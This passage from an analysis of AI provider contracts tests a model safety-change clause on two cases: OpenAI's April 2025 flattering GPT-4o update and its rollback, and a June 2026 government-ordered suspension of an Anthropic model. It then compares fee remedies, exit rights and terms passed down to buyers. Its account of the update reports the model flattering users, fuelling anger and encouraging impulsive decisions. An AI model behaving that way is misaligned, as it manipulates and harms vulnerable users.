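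> 8. A measure that meets paragraphs 1 to 3 is not a breach, and the Provider owes only what paragraph 7 requires for the measure's effects. If the Provider breaks paragraph 4, 5 or 6, it is liable for the resulting loss, within this contract's general limits.

The customer's largest concession is in paragraph 8, where it gives up any claim for lost profits when the provider acts properly. Most standard contracts already exclude that claim, so the customer loses little and gains the fee relief in paragraph 7.

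### April 2025 under the clause

Suppose a company ran a companion app on an alias that followed the GPT-4o version in ChatGPT, under a contract promising two weeks' notice of every change. OpenAI would have had to give notice of the flattering April 24 update even if the contract had a safety exception, because it was not responding to a danger. Without that exception, OpenAI would also have had to give notice before rolling the update back. If it had sent that notice on April 28, the app's users would have kept the flattering model until May 12.

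Under the clause, OpenAI could have rolled back the update immediately if it reasonably believed there was a material risk of serious psychological harm. By Sunday it had seen the model fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions, which is probably enough for an app whose users are often lonely. A company using the same alias to read invoices could argue that its use harmed nobody. But the clause applies to the model's behaviour as a whole, so the rollback would still be allowed if it was reasonably necessary. Keeping a separate copy of a faulty update for one customer would be hard to justify.

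A drafter can remove the remaining doubt by adding that the provider may reverse any update to an alias within 14 days without proving a danger. Customers would lose little, since few adapt their products to a new version that quickly.

OpenAI's system-prompt edit would not have reached this company, so the 24-hour message would have been more useful. Once the company knew the fault was flattery, it could have added its own instruction while it waited for the rollback. Paragraph 7's exit right would not have applied, because OpenAI replaced the version within about a day.

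### June 2026 under the clause

The order of June 12 meets paragraph 1(b), even though Anthropic thought the danger was minor. Suspending everyone was probably necessary that night, since Anthropic could not check nationality. Anthropic would have had to reconsider the suspension at the weekly reviews on June 19 and June 26. A firm in Ohio that offered proof of its employees' citizenship would at least have received an answer, and Anthropic might have had to explain why it could not restore that firm's access.

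Anthropic posted a notice on its status page well within 24 hours, but the clause also requires an email, which matters on a Friday night, when few people check a status page. The later explanation would have contained little detail because the government's letter gave no specifics, and no customer could have obtained them through a contract with Anthropic.

The duty to offer a substitute would have helped customers less than it seems. Opus 4.8 was available, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly any customer could have compared the two. A customer whose tests showed that Opus made too many errors could have left as early as June 22, nine days before Fable 5 returned. Customers who paid only for what they used would not have been charged for Fable 5 while it was unavailable, so paragraph 7 would mainly have helped those with prepayments or minimum commitments.

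Anthropic made a second change when it added a classifier before Fable 5 returned. This change is harder to justify under 1(a), because Anthropic believed the technique the classifier blocked had done no harm. This is why 1(b) includes a condition for lifting an order. The customer would still have been entitled to an explanation of how the classifier affected harmless requests, and to leave if the classifier ruined the customer's product for ten days and no substitute qualified.

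### What 19 days cost

Suppose a customer pays a flat $100,000 at the start of a 30-day month, or about $3,333 a day, and loses access to the model for 19 days, from day 6 through day 24. The table compares having no remedy with three separate remedies and a combination of the last two. In the rows with an exit, the customer leaves at the end of day 15, after ten days without service.

| Remedy | Customer gets back | Net cost | Days of service | Cost per day of service |
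|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | 11 | $9,091 |
| Service credit capped at 30% | $30,000 | $70,000 | 11 | $6,364 |
| Suspended fees | $63,333 | $36,667 | 11 | $3,333 |
| Exit after ten days, with a refund of unused prepayment | $50,000 | $50,000 | 5 | $10,000 |
| Suspended fees and exit after ten days | $83,333 | $16,667 | 5 | $3,333 |

A customer with only an exit right pays the most per day of service, because it still pays for the ten days it spent waiting. But an exit right can be worth far more over a longer contract. If the customer had prepaid $1.2 million for a year and left in the middle of the fourth month, it would recover $850,000, plus $33,333 if fees had stopped during the ten days.

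The service credit usually reduces a later bill, so it is worthless to a customer that leaves. Under many contracts, the provider also owes no credit when the law caused the interruption. Terms.Law proposes a compromise for those interruptions in which the customer receives no credits but stops owing fees after a stated period. If fees stopped only after the third day, the customer in the example would save $53,333.

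None of these remedies covers the customer's whole loss. If the customer rents another company's model for $4,000 a day during the suspension, it spends $76,000. Suspending its fees covers all but $12,667 of that, while the capped credit leaves it $46,000 short. These shortfalls don't include lost sales or staff time.

The provider may object that any financial loss discourages it from acting against a danger. With 200 such customers, suspended fees would cost it about $12.7 million over the 19 days. The objection is serious for penalties and damages for lost profits, which could make a cautious provider hesitate, but much weaker for suspended fees. The provider only gives up payment for a service it did not supply, and it saves some of the cost of running the model. The lost income also gives it a reason to restore the model promptly, although the weekly review has to guard against restoring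 it too soon.

### Promises to the customer's own buyers

A customer that sells a product built on the model should coordinate its contract with the provider and its contracts with buyers. If the provider may withdraw the model without liability but buyers can claim breach when the product stops, the customer bears the loss. Terms.Law advises using the same excuses for non-performance, substitution rights and time limits in both sets of contracts. In some places, slightly different terms are better for the customer.

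| What the provider may do | What the customer can safely promise its buyers | A promise that leaves a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a model at once | A function that meets a stated test score, using any suitable model | A product that runs on a named model |
| Give notice up to 24 hours after acting | Notice within 24 hours of hearing from the provider | 30 days' notice of every change |
| Add a filter that blocks some harmless requests | Accuracy measured on the requests the product answers, with blocked requests reported separately | An answer to every request |
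| Suspend a model for ten days before the customer may leave | A right for buyers to leave after 20 days | A right for buyers to leave after three days |

Under the last row, buyers must wait longer than the customer, which gives the customer ten days to install another model before it starts losing buyers. Buyers may refuse this term, and EU consumers may have rights to leave sooner that no contract can remove.

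A customer can lose money during a suspension even if its contracts with the provider and with its own buyers suspend fees on the same terms. Suppose the customer in the earlier example sells a contract-checking tool to 60 law firms for $3,000 a month each, or $180,000 in total. If both contracts suspend fees for 19 days, the customer saves $63,333 in fees to the provider but loses $114,000 in fees from the firms, a shortfall of $50,667. It can cover this from its own reserves, buy insurance if it can find any, or reduce its buyers' fees only for the features that stopped working.

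Under GSA's draft, a government contractor caught between the two contracts would have to pass its duties on to the model's developer and everyone else in the supply chain, or get statements from them that they comply. Sellers replied in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that a contractor often learns of a change only if the developer publishes release notes. They asked GSA to require notice only of what the contractor knows or could reasonably discover. That wording also suits private contracts, provided the seller must read its provider's notices and pass them on.

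The contract should also address responsibility for injuries. Under its standard agreement, OpenAI can require a customer to cover third-party claims related to the customer's application, and the usual cap of a year's fees does not apply. If OpenAI learned of a dangerous fault and left it in place, and an injured user of the customer's app sued OpenAI, the customer might have to pay for a fault it knew nothing about. A customer should ask to exclude from this obligation any injuries caused by a danger that the provider had confirmed but not reported. The National Law Review suggests a separate, higher cap for harm to third parties if the two sides cannot agree on unlimited liability.

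### What providers accept

The public evidence suggests that providers will negotiate with large direct buyers but rarely with anyone else. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that the major model companies use standard, non-negotiable terms and do not sign individual statements of compliance for customers further down the chain. The Coalition represents sellers who wanted a lighter clause, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, said that passing duties on was unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

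When the US government negotiated with OpenAI directly, the company agreed to refund discontinued services and to drop the rule that makes unpaid minimums due when a contract ends. Those concessions match most of paragraph 7. The Coalition similarly suggested that GSA negotiate with the leading model companies itself and publish a list of those whose terms it accepts.

Private buyers are getting somewhat better terms. Shelkey (2026), a lawyer who negotiates AI contracts, reports in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* that more of them now include performance benchmarks, accuracy thresholds and duties to remedy inadequate answers. Vendors still resist some of these terms, and the change is clearest where AI does critical work. An accuracy threshold takes time to write, but the parties could also use it to test a substitute model.

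Other parts of the model clause have some basis in standard terms. OpenAI already promises reasonable efforts to keep an emergency suspension narrow, and Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give notice and resume service. In their standard terms, neither company promises a tested substitute or weekly reviews after a safety change. A provider would probably find the reviews easy to accept, since they take little work and leave the decision to the provider. The substitute would be harder to accept, because it commits the provider to the customer's own tests and to keeping a second model available.

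A customer too small to negotiate can get some of the same protection on its own. It can test a second company's model before it needs one, avoid prepaying large sums, and promise its buyers a function instead of a named model. Anthropic's standard terms let a customer leave at any time by giving notice, so a customer with no separate spending commitment needs a working substitute more than an exit clause.
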